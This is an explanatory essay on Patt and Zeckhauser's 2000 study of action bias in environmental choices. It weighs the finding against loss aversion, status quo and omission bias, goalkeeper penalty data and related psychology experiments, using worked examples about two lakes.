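# Patt and Zeckhauser (2000) on action bias in environmental decisions

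## What do Patt and Zeckhauser mean by action bias?

Action bias is a preference for acting even when the usual good reasons for acting do not apply. In *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*, Patt and Zeckhauser (2000) argued that it shapes how people choose between environmental projects. In their surveys of hypothetical decisions, people who could help only one of two sites preferred improving one to keeping the other from getting worse. Some also chose an improvement that required them to do damage elsewhere.

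Anthony Patt is an environmental scientist, and Richard Zeckhauser is an economist at the Harvard Kennedy School who works on decision theory. Their paper reports that people like to act, which is surprising largely because Zeckhauser is one of the economists best known for showing that people like to stay put. Twelve years earlier, in the first issue of the same journal, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, had named what looks like the opposite tendency: people stick with what they already have more often than its merits justify. Psychologists kept finding similar things, and as late as 2007, Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues wrote in *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* that almost all the literature so far dealt with people who lean towards inaction.

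### Why doing nothing usually wins

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. For example, a town that would pay $1 million to clean up a dirty lake might demand $3 million to let a clean one become dirty. That ratio is realistic. In their 2002 book chapter, *Behavioral Perceptions and Policies Toward the Environment*, Patt and Zeckhauser cite extensive research in which people ask two to five times as much to accept a decline in environmental quality as they would pay for an equal improvement.

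People judge a change as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, which can move. In the same chapter, Patt and Zeckhauser describe a Vermont ski resort that applied in 1993 to put up lights for night skiing on Mount Mansfield. Opponents said the lights would ruin the area's rural character, and the state agreed only to a one-year trial. Night skiing failed commercially, but by the end of the season most of the opposition had faded because people had got used to a lit mountain, and the state let the lights stay.

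Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, combines the two ideas in a value function. In its simplest form, with *x* as the size of a change from the reference point, it looks like this:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \lambda x & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } \lambda > 1$$

The number λ says how much steeper the slope is for losses. (Kahneman and Tversky's own curve also bends, which gives it an S shape, but the kink at zero is the part that matters here.)

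An example with two lakes shows what this implies for environmental choices. Both lakes have the same water quality, but if left alone, lake A will stay as it is and lake B will lose 10 points. There is money to help one of them, either by raising A by 10 points or by holding B steady. Their total quality will be the same either way. If λ is 2, improving A has a value of 10 − 20 = −10, because A gains 10 points and B loses 10. Protecting B has a value of 0, because neither lake changes. A loss-averse person should therefore protect B.

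If that person instead treats B's decline as settled and measures from there, saving B and improving A are each a gain of 10, so there is no reason to prefer either. Neither starting point favors improving A, yet Patt and Zeckhauser's respondents chose it.

Status quo bias is a preference for the current state or the current choice beyond what its merits justify. In the 2002 chapter's environmental example, a community refuses to close a plant that does harm H because J jobs would be lost. The same community would reject a new plant that brought J jobs and did only H/3 of harm. The first refusal implies that the jobs are worth at least H, and the second implies that they are worth less than H/3. These valuations contradict each other, and the two cases differ only in which plant is already there.

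Samuelson and Zeckhauser looked for this bias by giving a questionnaire to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. In one question, the student inherits money from a great-uncle and picks one of four investments. Other versions offer the same four investments, but the great-uncle has already put a large part of the money into one of them, and the student can leave it there or move it at insignificant cost. Across the questions, students chose an option more often when it was the existing arrangement. Extrapolating from these results, they calculated that if two candidates would otherwise split the vote evenly, an incumbent would win 59% to 41%. With four equal candidates, the incumbent would take 38.5% and each challenger 20.5%.

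They also gave an example from outside the classroom. The West German government had to move a small town to make way for a lignite mine, and its specialists offered the residents scores of layouts for the new site. The residents chose one extraordinarily like their winding old town.

The finding has held up fairly well. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, reran four of the questions in two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 American online participants. They found the bias in the questions about safety budgets, investments and college jobs, but little or none when people chose the colour of a station wagon they had ordered. One explanation they offer is that changing the colour only requires telling the dealer, whereas someone thinking about a new job can easily imagine the trouble of moving house and making new friends, even if the question mentions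 neither. If so, part of what looks like bias in the jobs question may be ordinary prudence. Prudence probably doesn't explain all of it, since the investment question ruled out switching costs and people still tended to stay put, though less strongly than in the jobs question.

Omission bias is judging harm caused by an act as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* repeats the usual example of a parent who refuses a vaccine because it might hurt the child, even though the disease is more dangerous. An environmental example would be a park service that refuses to poison the rats on an island because the poison will kill some seabirds, even though the rats will kill more.

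These last two biases are easy to confuse because keeping things as they are usually requires no action. According to *Potential determinants of deductible uptake in health insurance*, the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron held that "status quo bias" had combined two separate claims, one that people like the current state and another that they are reluctant to act. If a sluice gate will open on its own tonight and drain a marsh unless somebody closes it, a person who likes the current state would close the gate, while a person reluctant to act would leave it alone. Lake B is like the marsh, since keeping it as it is takes effort.

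### Good reasons to act, and the habit without them

Patt and Zeckhauser (2000) write that people have a "penchant for action, often for good reasons." Action bias arises when people carry this habit over "to areas where those reasons do not apply," which makes it "nonrational." The penchant alone is therefore not action bias. Someone can be energetic, impatient and always starting projects without showing the bias, as long as the projects are worth starting.

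SciTechDaily's *Action Bias* (2022), a popular account of the research, credits Patt and Zeckhauser with three explanations for the penchant for action. Quick action helped our ancestors survive, acting shows other people what we can do, and acting teaches us something for next time. The last two can be excellent reasons to act today, while the first only explains where the habit came from.

In their 2002 chapter, Patt and Zeckhauser illustrate learning with a fishery manager who wants to get salmon past a dam but does not know which kind of fish ladder they will climb. She has to build one, watch the fish, and change the design if they ignore it. Even a ladder that fails is useful, because it helps her build a better one.

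To illustrate how someone might act to show competence, suppose a park hires a new manager, who replants an eroded riverbank in the first month. The bank might have recovered by itself. But the park's board cannot see good judgment directly, and a manager who wisely leaves the bank alone can look much like one who is neglecting the job. Replanting may therefore be sensible for the manager even if it does little for the river. Economists call such motives agency considerations. They arise because a decision maker acts for others, who reward or blame what they can observe.

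Suppose the manager's reasons for stepping in no longer apply. Nobody will monitor the fish, there will never be a second dam, and the board will never find out who did what to the riverbank. If the manager still prefers to step in when leaving things alone would turn out just as well, the habit no longer serves its purpose. Patt and Zeckhauser have this situation in mind, and they say explicitly that people like to bring about gains "quite apart from agency considerations." Their claim is about individuals, and it would hold even if no official ever had to please a voter.

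Environmental decisions are a good place to look for action bias because learning from the results is often a weak reason to act there. According to the 2002 chapter, damage to the ozone layer and changes to the global climate have no precedents and give people no chance to try again. People develop a habit of acting in places like kitchens and offices, where they see results quickly, and then apply it to problems where the results may take fifty years to appear.

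The word "nonrational" is open to question. If people enjoy making things better, economists would normally treat that as a taste, like a taste for gardening, rather than a bias. This objection is persuasive for a private garden but less so for a public lake, because the person choosing gets the satisfaction of improving the lake while the water quality affects the people who swim there.

### Letting a loss happen, and causing one

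The milder form of action bias is preferring to cause a gain when one could prevent an equal loss, as in the choice between lakes A and B. The name is slightly misleading here, because the chooser acts either way. But helping A produces a visibly better lake, while helping B produces a lake that looks the way it did last year. Omission bias explains little about this choice, since neither option is an omission. Loss aversion and status quo bias both favour B, or at best are neutral.

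Patt and Zeckhauser say people show strong action bias when they choose to reap a gain even though the same choice imposes a loss elsewhere. In a modified version of the example, both lakes will stay as they are if left alone, but an official can divert a dirty stream from A into B. Lake A would gain 10 points and B would lose 10. All the tendencies described above count against diverting the stream. With λ at 2, the diversion scores −10, compared with 0 for leaving the stream where it is. Diverting it also departs from the status quo, and the official would be causing the harm to B, which omission bias should make people reluctant to do.

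The lakes end up in the same condition in both examples, with A up 10 and B down 10, but the chooser lets B decline in the milder case and makes it decline in the strong one. That is why the strong form is the more startling result. A choice like this is evidence of bias only when the gain is no bigger than the loss. If the diversion raised A by 30 points and lowered B by only 10, even a loss-averse official who counted losses double would choose it (30 − 20 = 10).

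Patt and Zeckhauser relate their result to what they call "omission bias for losses" and do not present it as a refutation of the earlier work. The phrase suggests that people avoid acting when an act would do harm and prefer to act when it would do good. The strong form is hard to fit into this division because a single act does both.

### Why acting a lot proves nothing

Acting often is not enough to show either form of action bias. Bar-Eli and colleagues examined 286 penalty kicks from top leagues and championships and found that the goalkeeper dived left or right in almost 94% of them. This figure alone doesn't show a bias, because diving might be the best way to save a penalty. To show one, Bar-Eli and colleagues had to argue that staying in the centre works better. Keepers who stayed saved a third of the kicks, against 14% for those who dived left and 13% for those who dived right.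 However, keepers stayed only 18 times, so a third amounts to six saves.

In *Should I stay or should I go?*, other researchers reexamine the same penalties, add 1,043 from the German Bundesliga along with other data, and reject the claim that keepers dive too often. Both sides accept that keepers dive nearly every time, but they disagree about whether diving is a mistake.

A hypothetical survey avoids some of this trouble, because the researcher can stipulate what each choice will bring. Patt and Zeckhauser also made it arbitrary which site would be improved and which preserved, so a preference for one of the sites should not explain the pattern. But respondents can assume things that a question doesn't state, as Xiao and colleagues suspected of the people considering college jobs. Someone who assumes that an improving lake will keep improving, or that the damage to the other can be dealt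 with in next year's budget, has a good reason to choose the improvement.

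## What did the surveys ask, and what did people choose?

In their abstract, Patt and Zeckhauser report that people leaned towards improving a site, some of them even when they had to impose a loss. They give no sample sizes, percentages or statistical tests, so the abstract doesn't show how common or how strong the bias is. Librarians at the German National Library of Economics catalogued the paper under "contaminated site cleanup", which suggests that at least some of the scenarios involved past pollution.

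The result is hard to reconcile with Patt and Zeckhauser's 2002 chapter. In classifying environmental risks, the chapter listed losses as something people overreact to and gains as something they underreact to. People who react that way should be quick to help the site in decline. Both findings could still be true, since someone may be more upset by a decline than pleased by an improvement and yet choose the project that brings an improvement. The chapter contains no new data, so it doesn't settle the question.

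### Why the sites have to be interchangeable

Suppose a survey asks about a beach and a wetland, and the beach is always the site that would improve. If 75% of people choose the beach, they may simply prefer beaches to wetlands.

One remedy is to write two versions of the question and hand them out at random. In one version the beach would improve with help and the wetland would decline without it. The other version swaps them. Let *p* be the share who choose the beach when it is the site to improve, and *q* the share who choose the wetland when it is the site to improve. Then

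$$\text{lean towards improving} = \frac{p+q}{2} - \frac{1}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{lean towards the beach} = \frac{p-q}{2}$$

If *p* were 75% and *q* were 55%, to use invented figures, people would lean towards improving by 15 percentage points and towards the beach by 10. If they cared only about beaches, *p* might be 70% and *q* 30%, and the lean towards improving would be zero.

Patt and Zeckhauser's arbitrary framing should likewise rule out a preference for one of the sites. However, swapping the sites does not control for the several advantages of being the site that improves.

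### What did people compare the sites with?

The lakes in the earlier example are an illustration, not the wording of the surveys, but they show how the choice depends on the reference point. A loss-averse person who compares outcomes with today's conditions should protect B from its 10-point decline, while one who treats the decline as settled has no reason to prefer either lake.

A respondent could also compare the options with how the lakes used to be. In *The Challenge of Degraded Environments* (2011), Berger, Brown and colleagues, including Zeckhauser, use the term "authenticity bias" for a preference for a past state that no longer exists. They suggest that people who think about damaged land feel nostalgia for the old landscape and an urge to fix past mistakes. Such a person would see cleaning up lake A as repairing a loss, which makes it more like protecting lake B.

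That turns out to matter once the value function has the bend that Kahneman and Tversky gave it, so that each further point of loss hurts less than the one before. A simple function with this shape is

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} \sqrt{x} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2\sqrt{-x} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose both lakes are now 20 points below their unspoiled state. The function then gives these values, added over the two lakes:

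| Reference point | Help A | Help B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lakes today | −3.2 | 0 | B |
| The lakes as they would be without help | 3.2 | 3.2 | Neither |
| The lakes before pollution | −17.3 | −17.9 | A |

In the last row, helping A leaves the lakes 10 and 30 points below their old state, while helping B leaves both 20 points below. Extra damage to a badly damaged lake hurts relatively little, so letting one lake take more of the damage seems better than splitting it evenly. A loss-averse person can therefore prefer the improvement without having a preference for action.

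The same numbers apply to strong action bias, where the chooser causes the loss. Diverting a dirty stream from A to B would also leave the lakes 10 and 30 points below their old state, while doing nothing would leave both 20 points below. The person in the last row should therefore divert the stream, but the difference between −17.3 and −17.9 is so small that even a mild reluctance to do harm would probably outweigh it.

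The gap grows if helping lake A restores it completely. For example, if both lakes are only 10 points below their old state, helping A scores −8.9 and helping B scores −12.6. A survey could test this explanation by telling respondents that lake A has always been murky. If they still want to improve it, they are not trying to return it to a cleaner state.

### Might the improved site cross a bright line?

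People may value finishing a job for its own sake. A bright line is a salient threshold that people value crossing more than an equal change elsewhere. In their 2002 chapter, Patt and Zeckhauser mention research on company managers, who manipulate reported earnings to show a profit, beat last year's figure or meet the analysts' forecast. They also mention New York cabdrivers who set a daily earnings target. The drivers go home early on busy days and work long hours on slow ones, although they could earn more in less time by doing the opposite.

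Lakes also have thresholds, such as the minimum score for safe swimming. Suppose that minimum is 70 and lakes A and B both score 65. Helping A raises its score to 75, which opens it to swimmers. B's score falls to 55, but nobody was swimming there anyway. If losses count double, and ignoring the bend, helping A has a net value of −10 (a gain of 10 minus a loss of 20), before adding any value for crossing the threshold. People who value the crossing at more than 10 points would choose to improve A.

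If both lakes start at 75, raising A to 85 crosses no threshold, but letting B fall to 65 would close it to swimmers. A person who cares about the threshold should now protect B, whereas a person with action bias should still improve A. Varying the starting level would therefore distinguish between the two explanations, which swapping the lakes cannot do.

Patt and Zeckhauser relate action bias to bright-line behaviour in their abstract. Responding to a bright line can be rational. If the threshold actually decides whether children can swim, a change from 65 to 75 is worth more than a change from 55 to 65, even though both are 10 points.

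### Did people think the improvement would work better?

Someone may also choose to improve A because that project sounds more reliable. Sunderrajan (2022) proposes in *Are Actions Better Than Inactions* that people expect an action to turn out better than an inaction when they know nothing else about it. Both choices in the milder survey question require action, but "improve this lake" sounds more active than "keep that lake the same", so people might similarly expect it to turn out better.

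A respondent may also doubt the forecast that B will decline, and helping B is useful only if it would. Suppose she gives the decline a 40% chance and counts losses double. The expected loss of 4 points then counts as 8, so improving A scores 10 − 8 = 2, against 0 for protecting B, and she sensibly chooses A even though she is loss-averse. To prefer A, she must put the chance of decline below 50%, which is a lot of doubt about a forecast stated in the survey. But a respondent who weighs losses and gains equally needs hardly any doubt to prefer A.

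This objection is weaker against strong action bias, because it takes some effort to imagine that lake B will be fine after an official sends dirty water into it.

Strong action bias has a different problem, because moving pollution can be a good idea. In the 2002 chapter, Patt and Zeckhauser discuss a toxic waste dump that a town wants to make safe enough for a school. The town may have to burn and replace all the contaminated soil, which costs about the same whether it is slightly or very toxic. They say such costs make it desirable to concentrate pollution and delay the cleanup. A respondent who thinks this way could divert the dirty stream into B and expect to clean B properly later, at little extra cost. Another might reason that a town with two lakes needs only one good place to swim.

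Researchers could prevent these thoughts by telling respondents that the lakes are 500 miles apart and that nobody will ever clean up B, but only if they believed this.

### Do hypothetical answers count?

The surveys asked about hypothetical choices that did not affect any real lake. Bar-Eli and colleagues note that most studies of action and omission have used hypothetical questions, and that many economists distrust experiments without real financial incentives. They studied goalkeepers partly because a goalkeeper has a lot to lose by choosing badly.

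In the 2002 chapter, Patt and Zeckhauser sharply criticize contingent valuation surveys, which ask people how much they would pay for something like cleaner air. They suggest that looking for a credible version of the method may be like "the search for a unicorn". In one phone survey, people offered about the same amount to save the fish in one Ontario lake, in several lakes nearby, or in every lake in the province.

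Patt and Zeckhauser's own surveys avoid some of these problems because respondents choose between sites. People often exaggerate what they would pay, but exaggerating the value of both lakes equally would not change which one they prefer. The form of a question can still change the answer, though. In a survey of 92 people described in the chapter, most chose better air quality over a new computer, but most put a higher price on the computer. Patt and Zeckhauser say one possible reason is that people use a direct choice to show solidarity with the environmental movement. Either choice in the two-lake question would show that solidarity, so this motive should affect the answers less than in the computer survey.

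The Ontario result is more worrying. If people hardly notice whether they are saving one lake or a whole province's lakes, they may also hardly notice that a gain of 10 points at A equals a loss of 10 points at B. Someone who diverts the dirty stream might think "A gets clean and B gets a bit worse", even after reading that the changes are equal. They would then be choosing the diversion because they misjudged the sizes of the changes, not because they prefer to act. Researchers could test this by making B's loss two or three times as large as A's gain. If people still chose the diversion just as often, they were probably paying little attention to the numbers.

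Seeing both sites at once may also have affected respondents' choices. In another study from the chapter, people rated the importance of damage to coral reefs and of a rise in myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly. When rated first, the reefs scored 3.78 on a six-point scale and myeloma 3.24. When rated after the reefs, myeloma scored 4.36, apparently because the comparison reminded people that human health was at stake. Two lakes are much more alike than a reef and a cancer, so the effect on Patt and Zeckhauser's results may be small. But an official who deals with two lakes months apart doesn't compare them side by side as their respondents did.

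### Do people like the gain, or like causing it?

Both options in the milder form of action bias are actions, so people who improve A instead of protecting B may simply like improvements they can see.

The scenario for strong action bias tests more directly whether people like causing a gain, because the official can leave the stream alone. But diverting the stream also makes lake A cleaner, so the choice still doesn't separate a preference for the gain from a preference for causing it.

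A reversed version of the question could separate action bias from the other explanations. In it, the dirty stream is about to change course from A to B by itself, and the official can only stop it or let it happen. To use invented percentages, suppose 40% of people would divert the stream in the original version. If 40% would also let it change course in the reversed one, they like the result and don't much care who brings it about. If only 15% would let it change course, many people want the improvement only when they cause it themselves. That gap would be strong evidence of action bias, because omission bias should make people more willing to allow harm to B than to cause it. The lakes end up the same in both versions, so bright lines, concentrating pollution and nostalgia for clean lakes could not easily explain the gap.

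The psychologist Jonathan Baron has run experiments with a similar logic, in which he varied the status quo separately from whether an act or an omission led to the better outcome. People always judged an act more harshly than an omission when it led to the worse outcome. When it led to the better outcome, this difference shrank or reversed. This gives some support to the idea that people value causing good results, but in most of the experiments they still leaned towards omissions overall.

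## Why would people prefer to act, and do other experiments agree?

Some reasons for preferring to act apply even when nobody is watching, while others depend on being observed. Patt and Zeckhauser say the preference appears apart from agency considerations, so their surveys do not test whether people act to win credit or avoid blame.

### Who needs an audience?

People may have an inborn drive to act. In April 2015, Reddit put up a button and a 60-second timer that restarted whenever anyone pressed the button. The psychologists Aashna Sunderrajan and Dolores Albarracín (2021) mention that the countdown took two months to reach zero. If people have such a drive, they should act as readily in private as in public. They should also be inclined to act when acting does harm, but many people in experiments are reluctant to do that. An inborn drive also doesn't explain why someone would rather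 improve lake A than protect lake B, since both require action.

Another possibility is that people learn a rule of thumb favoring action at home and at work, then apply it to decisions about lakes. In their 2002 chapter, Patt and Zeckhauser compare frequent feedback to competition between products, because both eliminate bad choices. If so, people should favor action whether or not others are watching, but the preference should fade in those who quickly see when the rule fails.

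Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, also explain the opposite bias, omission bias, as a useful rule carried too far. They compare it to a student who learns that the area of a parallelogram is base times height and then applies the formula to a trapezoid. If people have one habit of acting and another of holding back, the explanation is incomplete unless it also predicts which one they will follow.

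People may also enjoy having caused a gain, even if no one else knows about it. Someone with this motive would have no interest in pressing a pointless button, and would get less pleasure from a lake that recovered by itself. This motive fits the choice between the lakes fairly well if improving A feels like an accomplishment and keeping B the same does not.

A warden who wants credit for visible effort has a reason to favour lake A, where visitors can see the improvement, but only if someone will know who did the work.

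Accountability to a superior or to voters, which is absent when a decision is private, could encourage either action or inaction, because they can blame someone for interfering as well as for neglect. In one experiment by Spranca and colleagues, a respondent preferred to leave a disease untreated although the treatment was less risky, because with treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred." A warden who expects such blame would probably leave a dirty stream alone, but if the board has been complaining about neglect, the same warden would probably be eager to start digging.

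Even in a hypothetical survey, respondents may choose as if they had an audience. They may imagine a newspaper reporting their decision, or they may have learned as children that adults praise effort and now praise themselves for it. Researchers could tell a random half of the respondents that they will have to defend their choice to a panel. If that group chose the improvement more often, the difference would show how much expecting an audience adds to the preference for acting.

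### Experiments in which people would rather not act

Spranca and colleagues asked 57 students at the University of Pennsylvania to judge John, a club tennis player about to face Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in another Lendl orders it himself while John says nothing. Lendl gets a stomach ache either way. The students rated John's silence as less bad than recommending the dressing in 65% of cases, and only one student rated an omission as worse. In a second story, a witness either lies to the police or keeps quiet. There, silence was rated less bad in 68% of cases, and nobody rated it as worse.

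Some students might have thought that recommending the dressing showed a stronger wish to hurt Lendl. In one ending of a follow-up with 36 people, John is about to recommend the dressing, but Lendl orders it first and John says nothing. Of the 33 people who said that John's intention was the same in both endings, 10 still judged the recommendation worse and none judged the silence worse. Some people therefore still showed the bias, but most no longer did.

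These stories involve only harm, whereas Patt and Zeckhauser were interested in gains. The same 36 people therefore read about Sam, a mechanic who sees a runaway train and can switch it to another track. Three men are on one track and two are on the other. Of the 32 people who gave usable answers, 21 thought it worse to switch the train towards the three men than to let it roll towards them, and nobody thought the reverse. When the train ended up heading for the two men, the better outcome, 10 ranked switching it above leaving it alone, 9 ranked it below, and 13 saw no difference. So people blamed Sam more for causing the worse result but, on the whole, gave him hardly any extra credit for causing the better one.

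In another experiment, 48 people rated the decision to treat or not treat an infection. One option carried a 15% risk of brain damage and the other 20%, and each person saw cases with the risks both ways round. They gave these average ratings, on a scale from −100 to 100:

| Imagined role | Treating, when safer | Doing nothing, when safer | Treating, when riskier | Doing nothing, when riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
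| Physician | 53 | 63 | −52 | −38 |
| Patient | 49 | 61 | −52 | −35 |
| Public health official | 46 | 62 | −68 | −38 |

People rated doing nothing higher than acting even when they compared two correct decisions. The average gap was about 13 points for the safer option and 20 for the riskier one. Baron and Ritov (1994) reanalysed these ratings in *Reference points and omission bias* and found that the difference between the two gaps was modest but statistically significant. People were therefore less averse to acting when it led to the better result, but they still didn't prefer it to doing nothing.

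Baron and Ritov had also asked, in a 1992 paper, whether status quo bias is mostly a reluctance to act. In some cases, they told participants that the status quo would change unless they acted. Participants then favoured letting it change. When both options required action, participants showed no preference for the status quo, and when both led to something new, they still preferred the one that required no action. Baron and Ritov add that Schweitzer did find status quo bias between two actions, so people probably also have some attachment to the current state that is separate from their reluctance to act.

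The milder choice between the lakes is also a choice between two actions. The 1992 results suggest that people would have no particular wish to keep B as it is, while Schweitzer's suggest that they would lean towards protecting it. Neither gives a reason to expect a preference for improving A.

### Can people want to cause gains but not losses?

The two biases would be compatible if people want to cause gains but not losses. This explanation fits the tennis story well, but the evidence about gains is weaker.

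Baron and Ritov asked 62 students at Ben-Gurion University to compare two investors who had each made 6,000 shekels, one by keeping his shares and the other by switching to another company. When the option each had passed up would have made 10,000, 68% of the students thought the investor who kept his shares felt better. When it would have made less than 6,000, 58% thought the investor who switched felt better, and 39% chose the one who kept his shares. The second difference is in the direction the reconciliation requires, but it was not statistically significant.

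The students gave almost the same answers when both options lost money. When the investors had avoided a bigger loss, 55% of the students thought the one who had switched felt better. Their answers depended on whether the result beat the alternative, and it made little difference whether the investors had gained or lost money.

That is a problem for Patt and Zeckhauser, because saving lake B from a 10-point decline beats the alternative by as much as raising lake A by 10 points. People who take pride in beating the alternative should be equally proud of either. To favour A, they have to measure from today's conditions, so that saving B counts as no change. Feelings about investments may differ from choices about lakes, though, and the students were comparing an act with an omission rather than two acts.

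Strong action bias is harder to explain. Suppose that each point of gain a person causes brings extra satisfaction *g*, and that each point of loss they cause brings extra guilt *h*. As before, λ is the weight on losses. Diverting the dirty stream from A to B then has the value

$$10(1+g) - 10(\lambda + h)$$

This is positive only if *g* is greater than λ − 1 + *h*. If losses count double and *h* is 0.5, *g* must be more than 1.5, so the pleasure of causing the gain must be worth more than 1.5 times the gain itself. Letting B decline while helping A involves no such guilt, so *g* only has to be more than 1 (assuming that protecting B brings no special satisfaction). The reconciliation can therefore allow for strong action bias only in people who enjoy causing gains a good deal more than they dislike causing losses, and the people who read about Sam's train seem to have felt the opposite.

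The train story closely resembles the diverted stream, because switching the train away from three men and towards two protects one group by endangering another. But switching leaves one fewer man at risk, whereas diverting the stream brings no overall improvement. Even so, people were about evenly split on whether switching was better or worse than letting the train roll towards two men. One person who objected said that Sam was trying to protect three people "but in the course causes two people to be injured."

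Similar objections come up outside the laboratory. Baron and Ritov mention an argument against seeding hurricanes to weaken them. Even if seeding reduced the total harm, a seeded hurricane would hurt different people, and whoever ordered the seeding would be responsible for harming them.

In an earlier study, participants were asked to imagine that flu would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and that a vaccine would prevent these deaths but kill some children itself. On average, those reluctant to vaccinate would accept about 5 vaccine deaths per 10,000. Their reluctance fell sharply when they learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway. That justification doesn't apply to diverting the stream, because the people who swim in B are not the people who swim in A.

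Perhaps people trade water quality more easily than lives. Someone who wouldn't divert a train toward another person might still be willing to move algae to B. If so, strong action bias should shrink when the harm at B becomes more personal. Researchers could test this by telling survey respondents that the dirty water will give swimmers at B stomach infections.

### Liking action when little is at stake

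Four experiments by Sunderrajan and Albarracín, which used actions that hardly matter, provide much better evidence that people like acting. The researchers asked 465 people online to imagine either flipping a switch or not flipping one, and to rate it on a seven-point scale. With no other information, flipping the switch scored 5.40 and not flipping it 4.34.

Other participants learned the outcome. When the outcome was saving energy in an empty room, flipping the switch scored 6.40 and leaving it alone scored 5.82. When the outcome was wasting energy, the scores were 3.13 and 3.19, which is no real difference. So people gave extra credit for acting when the outcome was good but no extra blame for acting when it was bad, nearly the reverse of what Spranca and colleagues found with the train. The reconciliation needs both effects, and each team found one. The stakes may explain the difference,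 since wasting a kilowatt-hour gives people little reason to feel guilty.

The advantage of acting fell from about 1.1 points to 0.6 when people knew the outcome was good, as we would expect if people who don't know the outcome expect actions to turn out better. Patt and Zeckhauser told their respondents what each choice would achieve, which should have reduced the effect of this expectation but may not have removed it.

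In the second experiment, 369 students rated pressing a button at 4.71 and not pressing it at 3.82. The gap disappeared when they imagined doing either one without any purpose, so people don't seem to value movement for its own sake, which is evidence against an inborn urge to do just anything. The third experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 990 Americans, again found that people preferred the action when they knew nothing else about it. Information about outcomes affected the ratings more than information about purpose.

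In the fourth experiment, 141 people made a real but very small choice. They could answer questions by selecting a button or by checking whether the right button was already selected. More than three-quarters chose to select the button themselves, although people rated that task as more effortful. Afterwards, they reported enjoying it about as much as the others enjoyed checking (2.99 against 2.79 on a five-point scale). This suggests that people choose to act because they expect to enjoy it, and that they may not get the enjoyment they expect. But each person rated only the task they had picked, so people who would have hated selecting buttons may have avoided it.

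Participants in these experiments had no boss or voter to impress, so the results are reasonable support for a private preference for acting. They provide less evidence about lakes A and B, where both choices are active, and no participant was asked to cause a loss to get a gain.

### Do goalkeepers dive because everyone dives?

Whether people favor acting or not acting may depend on what they regard as normal. According to norm theory, which Kahneman and the psychologist Dale Miller proposed in 1986, a bad result feels worse when people can easily imagine how it might have gone differently. It is usually easier to imagine not having acted than having acted, so people regret actions more than inaction. Bar-Eli and colleagues argue that the opposite is true of penalty kicks. Goalkeepers normally dive, so a keeper who stands still and concedes a goal can easily imagine having dived, and feels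 worse than one who dived.

They tested this idea by questioning 32 leading professional goalkeepers in Israel. Of these, 25 said diving was the normal choice and 7 said staying in the centre was. The answers about regret were less clear. Seventeen keepers said they would feel equally bad about a goal whatever they had done, and 15 of these gave the worst possible rating every time. Of the other 15 keepers, 11 said they would feel worse after standing still and 4 said they would feel worse after diving. This difference is in the predicted direction, but only 11 keepers gave the predicted answer.

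Norms can also change with recent events. Bar-Eli and colleagues cite experiments by Zeelenberg and others in which people thought it more normal for a coach to change the team after a heavy defeat, and to keep it the same after a win. People who hear that a lake is badly polluted may likewise think it normal to act. This could make them more willing to divert a stream, but it wouldn't give them a reason to help one of two lakes rather than the other.

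Goalkeepers also perform in front of a crowd, so even if they do dive too often, we can't tell from the penalties alone whether they are avoiding their own regret or other people's scorn.

It is also doubtful that keepers dive too often. When they stayed in the centre, 10 of the 18 kicks (56%) came there, compared with 29% of all kicks, perhaps because they were lucky or read the kicker well. A keeper who always stayed would presumably face the usual mix of kicks. Those who stayed saved 6 of the 10 central kicks and none of the others, so with the usual mix they would save about 17% (0.29 × 0.6). The same calculation gives about 12% for diving left and 11% for diving right. Staying in the centre is still better by this measure, but its advantage would disappear with 4 saves instead of 6.

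Bar-Eli and colleagues point out that if keepers always stayed in the centre, kickers would aim for the sides and staying would stop being a good idea. They claim only that keepers should stay more often given how kickers behave now.

Singh and Mukherjee (2026), in *Replication*, conclude that goalkeepers' diving "is not a sub-optimal action" and that its high frequency is no sign of bias. An online atlas of replications lists their paper as a replication of Bar-Eli and colleagues and codes the outcome as "statistically successful but flawed", which presumably means that the original pattern reappeared but did not justify the original conclusion. If Singh and Mukherjee are right, goalkeepers may well feel worse after standing still, but that feeling does not lead them to dive too often.

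## Does the wish to be seen acting distort environmental policy?

The wish to be seen acting probably distorts environmental policy in some cases, but Patt and Zeckhauser's surveys don't show this on their own. The further argument is that voters reward improvements they can see, and successful prevention leaves nothing to see, so officials who want to keep their jobs favor visible improvements over prevention.

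Patt and Zeckhauser (2000) mainly claim that people like causing gains even when nobody rewards them for it. According to SciTechDaily, they also concluded that this bias is stronger in people who decide on behalf of others, and that these people favour whatever will earn them the most credit. The abstract doesn't mention comparing them with people who decide for themselves, so this conclusion is probably based on theory rather than survey results.

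An official who acts for credit, like the park manager who replants the riverbank, isn't showing action bias. The voters may be biased, though, if they overvalue visible improvements.

### A dirty lot and a clean aquifer

Suppose a county has $10 million to spend. It can clean up the lot of an old battery factory, which would give residents a park worth $12 million to them. Or it can replace some corroding fuel tanks above a clean aquifer. If the tanks stay, there is a 30% chance they will leak in the next 20 years and do $60 million of damage, so replacing them is worth $18 million on average (ignoring discounting) and is what the county should do.

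The commissioner who decides this faces an election in two years. Say the park would win her 500 votes and a leak would cost her 2,000. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of a leak before the election is only about 3.5%, so new tanks would save her 70 votes on average, and she cleans the lot instead. The tanks would be better for her only if the chance of a leak before the election were above 25%.

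The commissioner and the voters can both be acting rationally. She wants votes, and they reward her for replacing the tanks because they can check that she did it. If nothing leaks afterward, they can't tell whether she prevented a disaster or wasted $10 million.

Real polluted sites do attract a lot of money. Berger and colleagues cite an argument that public fear led to large sums being spent on Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls notorious for its buried chemical waste, when the money could have reduced risks much more elsewhere. In their 2002 chapter, Patt and Zeckhauser mention a 1987 US Environmental Protection Agency report which showed that toxic waste dumps received ample federal funding while statistically much more dangerous risks, such as indoor air pollution, went largely unnoticed.

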